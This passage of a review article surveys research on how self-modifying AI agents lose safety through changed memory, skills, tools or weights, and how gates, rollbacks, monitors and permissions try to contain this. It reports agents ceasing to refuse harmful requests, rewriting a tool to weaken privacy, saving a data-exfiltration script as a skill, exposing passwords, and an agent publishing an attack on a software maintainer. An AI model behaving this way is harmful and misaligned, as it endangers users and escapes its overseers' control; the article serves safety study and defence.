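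A designer who tests an agent regularly has a fair chance of noticing a gradual decline in time to stop it. In the refund simulation, however, the test at round 50 would have given no warning. That test used only ten requests, so a few changed answers are enough to look like a collapse.

Later experiments don't support a general rule that safety declines slowly when an agent's weights change and suddenly when its memory changes. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) retrained three small models with two self-training methods. The models began by refusing 96 to 99 per cent of harmful requests, lost 15 to 20 percentage points within 200 steps, and levelled off at roughly 70 to 75 per cent by step 500. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in agents whose weights stayed fixed while their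 memories grew. Unsafe behaviour increased sharply at first and then stayed high for the rest of the runs, which lasted up to 800 steps. The pace of decline probably depends on what an agent learns as well as on which part of it changes.

### What the remedies recovered

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each kind of change. Most were a sentence or two added to a prompt.

| What changed | Remedy | Measure | Before the change | After the change | With the remedy |
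|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Describe memories as references, not rules | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory (40 constructed cases) | Same | Unsafe answers | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Tell the choosing step to consider safety | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Weights (a 7-billion-parameter model) | Further safety training | Safe answers | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
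| Tools from outside | Tell the agent to check each project first | Refusals | No comparison | 7.3% | 69.0% |

The prompts restored about 28 per cent of the refusals that SE-Agent had lost and 24 per cent of those lost through the workflow. The warning about outside tools helped much more, but the agent still accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects. For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues suggest scanning each new tool for flaws and having a second model check it again before reuse, but they did not test this.

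These results come from models from 2025 and earlier, which newer models have since surpassed. Many of the cases were artificial, and AI models judged many of the answers, although a person also judged the 40 constructed cases. For the memory results, Shao and colleagues also didn't rule out the simpler explanation that any long addition to a model's input, whatever it contains, makes the model follow its safety training less closely.

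### Whether the content of memories is the cause

Zhao and colleagues tested that explanation. Their agents learned only from harmless tasks, such as finding information on websites, and then faced harmful ones. The researchers removed the agents' memories and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. The table gives attack success rates on BrowserART, a set of harmful tasks for browser agents.

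| Model | No memory | With memory | Longer instructions, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Longer input made little difference, so most of the effect came from what the memories contained. Zhao and colleagues think this is because memories of successful work describe how to carry out a task but almost never when to decline one. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents less safe, even though each was harmless by itself.

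In a related experiment with memories collected in advance, attack success rose in all 21 combinations of seven models and three benchmarks. Part of this rise reflects greater competence. In a simulated household, 18 to 39 per cent of the newly unsafe cases, depending on the model, occurred mainly because memories had taught the agent to format its commands correctly. The agent had previously failed at the harmful task because of a formatting error, not because it refused. These cases still add to the harm, but a designer would be wrong to conclude from them that the agent had lost a safeguard.

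Changes in an agent's workload can also look like a loss of safety. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) had an agent with memory process 1,867 emails from one mailbox at the energy company Enron, covering the months before the company's collapse in 2001. Violations such as disclosing confidential information accumulated over time, but they also accumulated for an agent without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. Without this comparison, readers could have blamed memory for the whole increase.

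To separate the two effects, Al-Tawaha and colleagues saved copies of an agent's memory at different stages and gave every copy the same test questions. They counted an answer as a violation only if it was unsafe with memory, safe without it, and its unsafe content could be traced to something the agent had stored. The violation rate still rose as memories accumulated. In one case, an agent summarised severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 to two employees as a range, then told a third employee to expect £20,000. The effect also appeared in agents like OpenClaw, which keep their memories in plain text files and can run commands on a user's computer. Some of these agents exposed passwords while following notes they had written for themselves.

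When the researchers shuffled the agents' experiences, the total content mattered more than the order. But this method doesn't measure the overall effect of memory, because it ignores cases in which memory made an unsafe answer safe.

### Tests with 2026 models

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) counts changes in safety in both directions. It tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, finances and health records. Before the safety tests, one copy of each assistant could revise its instructions, memory procedures or tools while doing other jobs, and a second copy could not. Both copies then took the same tests.

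Self-modification made failures more common overall. The self-modifying copies failed 1,105 of their 3,435 attempts (32 per cent), and the fixed copies failed 833 of theirs (24 per cent). Only the self-modifying copy failed on 514 tests, but only the fixed copy failed on 242. Chance may account for many of the 242 cases, since agents often behave differently when they repeat a task. The gap in failure rates may also be somewhat too large, because the researchers' software kept rewording tests to find ones that only the self-modifying copy would fail.

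In the paper's final selection of tests, self-modifying assistants failed 316 of 720, while the fixed ones failed none. The fixed assistants' perfect record results from how the search selected tests. These figures can be used to compare the kinds of failure the search found, but not to estimate how often failures would occur in ordinary use.

Within that selection, changes to tools and skills led to failures in 56 per cent of tests, compared with 39 per cent for changes to instructions and 37 per cent for memory. One assistant rewrote a tool so that it hid private details only on request instead of by default. GPT 5.6 Luna failed least often, at 30 per cent, and Kimi K2.5 most often, at 61 per cent. The self-modifying assistants also completed more tasks, 47.2 per cent compared with 35.7 per cent, so a company that measured only task completion would have seen an improvement.

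Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads Kimi K2.5's written reasoning before the model acts. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. For assistants that had changed their tools, it caught only 55 per cent of harmful outputs. An assistant's reasoning about using a tool can be innocent if the flaw is inside the tool's code.

Skills can also carry harm from one user's request into another's. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and to save this as standard practice. Much later, someone asks for the project's standard scripts, and the agent installs that script again. Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for learning skills, all using the model MiniMax-M2.7. Every combination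 wrote unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in a new session that contained only innocent requests.

The researchers made nine of the 21 tasks in each run malicious, so the results do not describe an agent with ordinary users. Six combinations did not carry harm into the new session, which suggests that saving an unsafe skill does not always lead to later harm, because the agent must also retrieve the skill and follow it. In a test on OpenClaw, checking skills both when the agent wrote them and when it reused them reduced harm in the new session from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent.

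### Self-modification that kept agents safe

Liu and colleagues offer the clearest evidence that an agent can retrain itself and still refuse harmful requests. In each small model they examined, they found that fewer than 2 per cent of features (recurring patterns of internal activity) contributed to refusals. In one model, switching these features off cut refusals from 96.2 to 48.7 per cent, while changing randomly chosen features had no consistent effect.

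They then let the models train themselves as before, but added a penalty whenever activity in the refusal features moved away from its original pattern. The models still refused more than 95 per cent of harmful requests and became about as capable as they did without the penalty. The researchers report the same level of safety for a larger model and for runs of up to 5,000 steps.

This is a strong result, but the models also refused some harmless requests, a problem Liu and colleagues kept below 18 per cent by adjusting the penalty. Within that limit, a shop's agent could still turn away more than one honest customer in six. The paper also gives two different strengths for the penalty, 0.1 and 0.8, which makes the experiment harder to repeat. The tests measured only refusals of openly harmful requests, so they don't show whether a model would still recognise a phishing site or remain teachable.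 Engineers also had to choose the features and set the penalty before training began. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* treats it as an open question whether an agent can stay safe if people have no influence on its goals, feedback or changes.

For agents that learn through memory, Zhao and colleagues tried storing examples of refusals alongside examples of completed tasks. This prevented much of the rise in unsafe behaviour, even when the memory also contained examples of harmful tasks the agent had carried out. But the agents completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they became too ready to refuse.

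Agents that edit their own values don't always drift towards worse behaviour. In *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), 25 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, with personalities ranging from deeply helpful to ruthless, competed for water in a simulated world. Each could edit a file describing its values and moral rules, while the simulation kept the original. Across nine runs, the agents added 111 moral rules, 27 of them about not deceiving themselves. A ruthless character called Drusa wrote, "I will not use spiritual language to mask the will to power."

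This is weak evidence that the agents became better. Many died before they could edit their files, and the prompt may have encouraged changes by showing each agent its original and current descriptions together. Ng and colleagues also point out that an agent may not follow a new rule in its file.

### Layered mutability

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a framework of five layers for agents that run for long periods: the model's original training, its later safety training, the agent's description of itself, its memory, and any changes to its weights while in use. Tallam argues that the main danger is drift through many updates that each look reasonable, rather than a sudden turn to bad behaviour. Designers are likely to miss this drift if they watch the self-description, which is easy to read, while the agent's behaviour changes through layers that are harder to inspect.

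To compare the layers, Tallam defines a "governance load" g:

g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects what the agent does later, r is how easily people can reverse a change, and o is how easily they can observe it. All four run from 0 to 1, and the 0.05 prevents division by zero. For memory, the calculation is

0.70 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.35) / (0.55 + 0.05) = 0.364 / 0.60 = 0.61

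| Layer | How often it changes (μ) | Later effect (c) | Reversibility (r) | Observability (o) | Load (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Safety training | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Changes to weights | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

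By this measure, the self-description changes most often but is the easiest layer to govern. This ranking depends heavily on the numbers, which Tallam chose as illustrations and did not measure. Weights get a reversibility of only 0.10, but a designer who has saved a copy can restore them completely. Raising that value to 0.95 lowers their load from 0.90 to 0.05. The formula is more useful as a list of things to check than for scoring an agent, and it suggests that good backups could make an otherwise obscure layer much easier to govern.

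### Restoring the self-description but keeping the memory

Tallam also tested what happens when designers restore only one layer. An agent running on GPT-4.1 mini began with a self-description that emphasised caution and uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, and let the agent store memories of users who wanted speed and confidence. Then Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories.

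The agent answered five difficult questions, such as whether to install a security update with incomplete information. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style. The average was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the new description and memories, and 5.4 after Tallam restored the original description. The "hysteresis ratio", the share of the change that remained, was

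(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two-thirds of the change survived, although the self-description file contained the original text. The judge's score for how well the answers matched that text fell from 7.0 to 3.6, so the file no longer described the agent's behaviour well.

The experiment was small and used one model, five questions and an AI judge. A follow-up pilot used two models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and ten questions. It measured how far each answer differed from the original agent's answer instead of using a judge. The ratio, based on a measure of difference in meaning, was 0.78 for GPT-4o mini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

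Tallam explains that these ratios are not confirmation, because the "memory" in the pilot was a fixed set of 50 short technical questions and answers unrelated to the test questions. Adding any text to a model's input can change its answers, and these examples may have encouraged short ones. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters at the start and 575 after Tallam restored the description but kept the 50 items. The pilot therefore cannot separate a lingering effect of the agent's earlier behaviour from the effect of different input text. Tallam planned a larger study with 2,700 answers, including a comparison in which the agent receives irrelevant text of the same length.

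Zhao and colleagues showed through their comparison with longer instructions that the content of memories can matter, but they measured responses to harmful requests, not what remains after a partial rollback. In Tallam's first experiment, the memories also recorded what users had asked for, so an agent that keeps giving quick answers to people who want them may be following its memory as intended.

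The planned study also includes a condition in which Tallam restores the original description and clears the memory. The result of this condition is known in advance. The model keeps nothing between calls, so it would receive exactly the same input as at the start, and its answers could differ from the original ones only through the randomness in how models choose words. The ratio of 0.68 therefore shows that restoring one file was not enough, which is a good reason to restore all of them, but it doesn't show that the agent had changed irreversibly.

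A complete rollback must also cover any changed weights and anything the agent derived from its memories, such as the copied skills in the EVOMAL attack that Chen and colleagues describe.

### Choosing which version to restore

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that decide whether an agent has permission to act. The original program checked permission before every action. Language models edited it to run faster, for instance by reusing an earlier answer until the permission's version number changed. Programs edited this way passed every test. The researchers then added a rule that let someone higher up withdraw permission without changing the version number. Many of the faster programs kept allowing actions after permission had been withdrawn, while the original program remained correct.

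In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 edited the programs, and the system used code from the Darwin Gödel Machine to store and select versions. When the system relied on scores from before the new rule, it kept running an unsafe program in 22 of 48 histories, although the archive contained a correct version every time. Retesting the stored versions under the new rule removed all 22 failures on the main tests, but three programs still failed separate tests with new combinations of events.

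A system can also detect a failure and do nothing about it. Many systems keep the current program if every proposed replacement fails its tests, even if the current program has failed too. Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with one that returns to the original program. In all 14 cases where the current program and both replacements failed, keeping the current program left an unsafe program running, while returning to the original restored safety.

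Repairs also worked better when models started from the original program instead of the broken version. Three weaker models each had six rounds to repair programs from a shared set of 42 that had become unsafe. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models had edited the broken version, compared with one when they had edited the original. Stronger models left fewer failures, but a system still needs something safe to run during a repair.

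Systems could stay safe and still keep some of their improvements. In a further set of trials, systems that returned to an earlier version only after testing it under current conditions ended with fully correct programs and cut running costs by more than 43 per cent, not counting the cost of the tests. However, when one rule change made every stored program incorrect, the only safe choice was to pause until a new version passed.

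The researchers in these experiments had advantages that many designers lack. The original program was correct, whether something was permitted had a definite right answer, and the researchers assumed their tests were accurate.

What triggers a rollback also matters. *MemSkill* (2026) describes a system that saves an agent's memory-handling skills after every round and returns to the best-performing version if performance drops. This rule protects against changes that make the agent worse at its job, but not against unsafe changes that improve its score. If the shop's agent used the same rule with customer ratings, its habit of offering unnecessary refunds would survive, because a later version that dropped the habit would be rolled back if ratings fell.

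## Testing each change before it is kept

A gate is meant to stop a bad change before it takes effect, whereas rollback repairs it afterward. The agent proposes a lasting change, and a system that the agent cannot edit tests the change and decides whether to keep it. Benchmark selection in the Darwin Gödel Machine and the test protocols in FDA change plans follow the same idea.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang et al., 2026) describes several recent systems that test changes before keeping them. MOSS, which rewrites the source code of agents like OpenClaw, tests each rewrite on failures that occurred in use. It then asks the user for approval and restores the old version if the new one fails its health checks. HarnessX also retests the agent on tasks it could already do. Self-Harness uses two sets of test tasks, and accepts a change only if the total score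 rises on at least one set and falls on neither.

Separating the gate from the agent doesn't guarantee an independent judgement. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that two evaluators can share blind spots. If the shop's agent and the model that checks it both treat a needless refund as good service, the second model's approval is weak evidence that a change is good.

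### The self-healing harness

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built a gate for agents that write their own rules of behaviour. The rules are short texts, averaging 348 characters, and the model's weights stay fixed. The agent cannot edit the evaluator, the gate, the stored test cases or the record of decisions. The system works as follows:

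1. **Detection.** An evaluator scores the agent's progress from 0 to 1 after every turn. It raises an alert if a score falls more than 0.15 below its best value, or if ten turns bring no real gain and the best value is still below 0.5. If a closer check confirms a failure, the system saves the session as a test case.
2. **Proposal.** The agent reads the alert and writes a rule to prevent the failure. The rule takes effect provisionally, since nobody could test it otherwise.
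3. **Replay.** The system reruns up to three sessions with the same kind of failure. It also reruns up to two "protected" cases, which are saved sessions that scored well on at least one other measure. The rule must raise the relevant score by at least 0.05 in one failed session. The gate rejects it if any score in any of these sessions falls by 0.05 or more.
4. **Forward trial.** If replay is impossible or inconclusive, the system watches the next three sessions instead. It keeps the rule if the failure stops or becomes at least five percentage points less common.
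5. **Re-testing.** The system also replays all its saved cases with all the current rules in force, and looks for any score that has dropped by 0.05 or more.

Suppose the shop's agent sends a replacement lamp to an old address, then writes the rule "confirm the customer's address before doing anything else". When the case is replayed with this rule, the lamp goes to the right address. But in a protected case, the agent now asks a customer who only wanted a delivery date to confirm her address, so the gate rejects the rule.

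The forward trial is a much weaker test. The three new sessions may be easier than the earlier ones. The trial also has no protected cases, so it can't detect damage to other behaviour. If the system has no earlier record of the failure, it sets the earlier failure rate to 100%, and a rule then passes if just one of the next three sessions avoids the failure.

### What the gate caught

Tayebati and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5). The tasks came from AppWorld (168 tasks operating apps through code), Terminal-Bench (10 command-line tasks) and τ²-bench (50 airline and 114 retail customer-service conversations). Each model attempted every task four times with the harness and four times without it, which gave 16 matched comparisons.

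The agents proposed 2,306 rules, of which the gate kept 1,244 and rejected 1,062. Of the rejected rules, 383 were rejected because they failed replay. Of these, 211 (55 per cent) had fixed the original failure but damaged protected behaviour, and the other 172 had not fixed the failure. Another 420 rules passed replay, so about a third of the rules that fixed their failure (211 of 631) did detectable damage elsewhere.

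This is good evidence that a gate should not accept a change just because it solves the problem that prompted it. The exact share is less certain. The gate probably missed some damage because each test included at most two protected cases. But agents also vary from run to run, and the researchers did not repeat replays to check whether the same rule would get the same result.

The gate also kept many rules without the stronger test. Tayebati and colleagues attribute all the remaining decisions to forward trials. If so, 824 of the 1,244 rules the gate kept (66 per cent) never passed a check on protected behaviour. Replay seems to have played a larger role in their log of individual tests, so this figure may be too high. On Terminal-Bench, where replay was impossible, the gate kept all 70 proposed rules.

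Average task scores were higher with the harness in all 16 comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. The largest increase was in GPT-5.6 Terra's score on AppWorld, which rose from 0.701 to 0.723. The researchers did not test a version that applied every proposed rule immediately, so we don't know how much the gate contributed, and the agents might have improved as much or more without it.

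The harness also raised total spending by 72 per cent. Attempts took between two and nearly nine times as long on average, mostly because the agent had to wait for the evaluator after every turn.

### Approved rules that did harm together

For five of the 16 comparisons, Tayebati and colleagues tracked how the harness's advantage changed as rules accumulated. The advantage changed in different directions in the two AppWorld runs among these five. The table gives the average difference in score between the agent with and without the harness.

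| Part of the run | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | +0.017 | +0.031 |
| Second quarter | +0.009 | +0.001 |
| Third quarter | +0.006 | +0.040 |
| Last quarter | −0.016 | +0.018 |
| Active rules, first to last quarter | 13 to 70 | 10 to 47 |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent did worse in the end than if it had written no rules, even though each rule had passed the gate. The rules may have contradicted one another, or there may have been too much text for the model to use well. By the last quarter, the agent was reading 2.5 times as much text per turn as the one without the harness.

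One declining run does not establish a general pattern. The decline had a p-value of 0.02, but across five runs, chance alone would produce at least one result that extreme about one time in ten. In three of the five runs, the advantage tended to grow as rules accumulated.

The re-test of all rules was meant to catch this kind of problem, but it covered only saved failures, and the decline was spread across ordinary tasks. Its threshold was a drop of at least 0.05 in a single case, while the average deficit in the last quarter was 0.016. Replaying an old session also may not reproduce the clutter of rules that the agent faces in a new one. A designer could cover part of this gap by regularly comparing the whole agent with its original version on a fresh sample of ordinary tasks.

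### Why separate approvals do not limit the total

Small losses can add up if a gate compares each version only with the previous one, as with the hiring agent's widening gap in selection rates. Researchers who study medical prediction software call this "bio-creep", as Wu, Yin and colleagues note in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025).

Harmless changes can also become harmful in combination. One new tool might let the shop's agent look up any customer's address to print a label, and another might let it answer questions about any order number. Each could pass its own tests, but together they could give a stranger someone's address. An agent with 70 rules has 70 × 69 / 2 = 2,415 pairs to check, not counting groups of three. Gong and colleagues say that knowing which safety properties still hold when separately tested changes operate together is an open problem.

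Even without interactions, rare mistakes become likely over many approvals. Suppose that each approved change has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful in a way the gate missed, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one such change among 100 is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63 per cent. Reducing the chance per change to 0.1 per cent brings the total down to about 10 per cent, but after 1,000 approvals it is back to 63 per cent.

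Mistakes are not independent when they have a common cause. If the shop's tests include no bereaved customers, the gate could miss every change that makes the agent treat them badly. In the extreme case, either all 100 changes are harmful or none are. The chance of any harm is then only 1 per cent, but the damage would be far greater. The average number of harmful changes is one both in this case and when mistakes are independent, and the 63 per cent figure alone is a poor guide to how bad the outcome could be.

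The chance of a mistake may also rise over time. An agent that has adopted one bad rule may propose others that build on it, and repeated use of the same tests favours changes that happen to suit those tests. If the risk per approval rises steadily from 1 to 3 per cent over 100 approvals, the chance of at least one harmful change is about 87 per cent. The risk per approval could also fall, for instance if the designers add a new test after every mistake they find.

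To help designers notice such patterns, Chen and colleagues recommend recording each change and how the system selected it. They also want safety checks both when a system adopts a change and when the agent later uses it.

### Statistical guarantees for repeated changes

The simplest gate keeps any change that raises the agent's score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small Qwen2.5 models that revised their own instructions for solving school mathematics problems. The gate scored every change on the same 40 problems, and a separate set of 120 showed whether the change had really helped. When the researcher planted one harmful instruction for the agents to remove, 30 to 42 per cent of the changes the gate accepted brought no real improvement. When no real improvement was available, the gate still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run.

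PACE replaces the simple comparison with a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and ignores any problem that both versions solve or both fail. The stake grows by 50% if only the new version is right and falls by 50% if only the old version is right. PACE keeps the change once the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, but one early loss raises the requirement to ten wins. If the new version is no better, the stake does not grow on average, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. In the test with the planted instruction, PACE kept only the one real improvement.

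That 5 per cent limit applies to each proposal, not to the whole run. If 100 useless proposals each had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, at least one would almost certainly pass.

Wu and colleagues limit the risk for the whole run by making each test stricter than the last. One of their schedules allows test number k an error probability of

0.05 / (k × (k + 1))

This gives 2.5 per cent for the first test, 0.83 per cent for the second and 0.045 per cent for the tenth. The sum never exceeds 5 per cent, however many tests there are. The chance of at least one mistake can't exceed that sum, whether or not the mistakes are independent, whereas the 63 per cent figure was calculated by assuming that they are. Each test must still be valid given everything that came before it, which usually requires fresh evidence.

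Because the error limit shrinks with each test, later tests reject many useful changes. In one of Wu and colleagues' calculations, a test with a 5 per cent error limit and at most 512 comparisons detects a modest improvement 29 per cent of the time. Under the limit for the tenth test, this falls to 5 per cent. In simulations of 40 rounds, between 3 and 4 per cent of runs had a mistaken approval when every test used a 5 per cent limit, compared with about 0.2 per cent under the shrinking limit. But nearly all the mistaken approvals it prevented were of changes that had no effect, and the final results were slightly worse because it also blocked real improvements.

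Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, adapts this method for an LLM agent that edits its own instructions and step limits. The gate corrects for the possibility that an edited agent may face different situations from the old one. Sengupta does not prove that the combined method is safe. The paper's live coding experiments did not use this gate because it took too long to run, so their scores are not evidence of how well it works.

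Guarantees can also cover the size of the gains. Cai and colleagues keep a change only if the improvement on tasks the agent used to fail is greater than the largest possible loss on tasks it used to complete. They prove that, with high probability, the guaranteed gains add up over many changes as long as the tasks and the scoring stay the same.

Changes become harder to approve as the agent improves. Suppose the agent completes 97 per cent of its tasks, and the gate allows for an average loss of up to five percentage points on those tasks. A new version must gain more than 0.97 × 5 = 4.85 points from the tasks the old version failed, but only three points are available. The gate will therefore reject every change, even one that lets the agent complete every task. Measuring each candidate's actual losses can remove this limit, but as the gains get smaller, confirming them takes more tests.

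In an experiment with data-science problems, Cai and colleagues' gate accepted only two of 288 proposed changes. Later tests suggested that 26 to 39 per cent of the proposals met the target for improvement, depending on how the agent had generated them, though these estimates were very uncertain. A gate that rarely accepts bad changes can therefore still reject most of the good ones. Designers under pressure to show progress may be tempted to loosen it.

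All these guarantees concern a measured score, usually an average. Wang and colleagues' two-gate rule also limits how flexible the agent can become, but it too relies on test errors. A habit that raises the score, like the agent's needless refunds, could pass all of these tests. An average can also rise while a small group of customers gets worse treatment. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot repair a badly chosen objective or contaminated test data. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) shows that whoever can corrupt the tests can steer the agent. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, a survey from November 2026, still lists verifiable safety guarantees for self-modifying code as an open research direction.

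### Permissions for an agent that has changed

Besides using a gate to control which changes the agent keeps, the designer must decide what the changed agent is allowed to do. Suppose the shop tests the version of its agent that asks for photographs, then lets it issue refunds. Three weeks later, the agent has different instructions and two new tools, but is still issuing refunds under the same permission.

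The shop could tie the permission to the exact version it tested, so that any change cancels it. This would be safe but impractical for an agent that edits itself every night. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose a more flexible permission with three parts:

- a fixed ceiling on what the agent may ever do under the permission
- the authority it has at the moment, which can rise or fall below that ceiling
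- a list of the kinds of change that the permission can survive

The shop might set a ceiling of €50 per refund and start the agent at €20. The agent's limit could rise to €50 after good results, but going above that would require a new decision by the shop. The shop might also let the agent add memories but not tools that send data outside the company. If the agent added such a tool, the permission would be suspended before its next protected action, even a €5 refund.

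The fixed ceiling matters because the agent helps produce the evidence about its own performance. If high ratings could raise the ceiling, the agent would gain authority by giving away refunds. Zhang and Zhang prove that changes to the agent cannot take it past the ceiling, provided a monitor outside its control checks every protected action and never underestimates the action's effects. The proof does not show that actions below the ceiling are sensible, and an agent limited to €50 can still refund the wrong people.

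A permission can also become outdated when an unchanged agent moves to a new step in its task. Permission to draft an email, for example, should not automatically cover sending it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues for checking permission each time an agent uses a tool instead of granting broad trust at the start. The paper reviews 89 sources and identifies such checks during operation and limits on combined effects as the main unsolved problems.

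Copies make those combined effects harder to limit. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) considers agents that create successors, keep several versions running and sometimes return to an old one. Each version might pass its own check, but the shop needs to limit the total authority of all the versions running at once. If four versions each have a daily refund budget of €500, the shop could lose €2,000 a day, so it would need one budget for all of them. Restoring an old version also should not restore permissions the shop has since withdrawn.

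## Evidence from agents in use

The evidence from agents in use consists mostly of usage statistics, accounts of particular incidents and figures that AI companies publish about themselves. In an experiment, researchers can run an unchanged copy of an agent beside the one that modifies itself. People who use agents for ordinary work rarely do this, so it is much harder to tell whether self-modification caused a change in behaviour.

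### How closely people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two samples. The first is a set of sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic can follow these sessions from start to finish. The second is 998,481 tool calls chosen at random from its public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message.

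Anthropic measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, and only the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it, as well as better models.

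The study also measured how supervision varied with the user's experience and the difficulty of the task.

| Measure | Less experience or simpler tasks | More experience or harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions in which the user approves all actions automatically | About 20% (users with fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% (experienced users) |
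| API tool calls with some human involvement | 87% (simplest tasks) | 67% (complex tasks) |

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic takes this as a sign that these users monitor the agent and step in when necessary. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who still use the product after 750 sessions may also have trusted it more from the start.

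Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These pauses leave the user some control even when nobody is watching closely, provided the agent stops at the right moments. Anthropic did not establish that it does.

In the API sample, 80 per cent of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73 per cent seemed to involve a person, and only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible. Claude made these judgements, and manual checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. But a customer's staff might review an agent's work in a system that Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic also couldn't always distinguish real actions from tests.

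None of these figures measures changes that agents make to themselves. Suppose the online shop's service agent ran on Claude and saved its note recommending refunds. In the API sample, this might appear as one harmless and reversible file edit. Anthropic analysed each API call in isolation, so it couldn't connect that edit with unnecessary refunds three weeks later. The study is good evidence about how people supervised one company's models, mostly in programming, in late 2025 and early 2026, but it can't show whether designers controlled how their agents changed.

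The *2025 AI Agent Index* by Staufer and colleagues describes what products allow, not what people do with them. According to its website, 24 of the 30 products were new or received major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. Thirteen operated at the two highest levels of autonomy, where the user only approves or observes. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of these thirteen. The other nine may have been tested privately, but outsiders have no published baseline to compare later versions with. The index concentrates on widely used products, so it has little bearing on agents that individuals set up for themselves.

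### An agent with an editable "soul"

Many people set up their own agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program by Peter Steinberger. OpenClaw users can direct an agent through a messaging app such as WhatsApp without writing any code, according to the United Nations University's *The lobster in the machine*. The programmer Simon Willison published a list of tools from one OpenClaw session, which includes tools for writing and editing files and running commands.

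Each OpenClaw agent has a plain text file called SOUL.md that describes its personality and rules. The default version includes instructions for the agent to modify the file, so an agent that rewrites its own instructions is doing what OpenClaw's developers invited it to do.

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. Willison notes that the post accused Shambaugh of prejudice. The agent later published an apology.

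Shambaugh investigated the case in a series of posts called *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent's operator, who had set it up, eventually contacted him anonymously. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. After that, they mostly sent replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

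#### Who wrote the instructions

The operator also supplied the agent's SOUL.md file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, "call things out" and not "stand down" when it was right. The file also included the rule "Don't be an asshole". It contained no instruction to harm anyone and nothing like the elaborate prompts that people use to get around a model's safety training.

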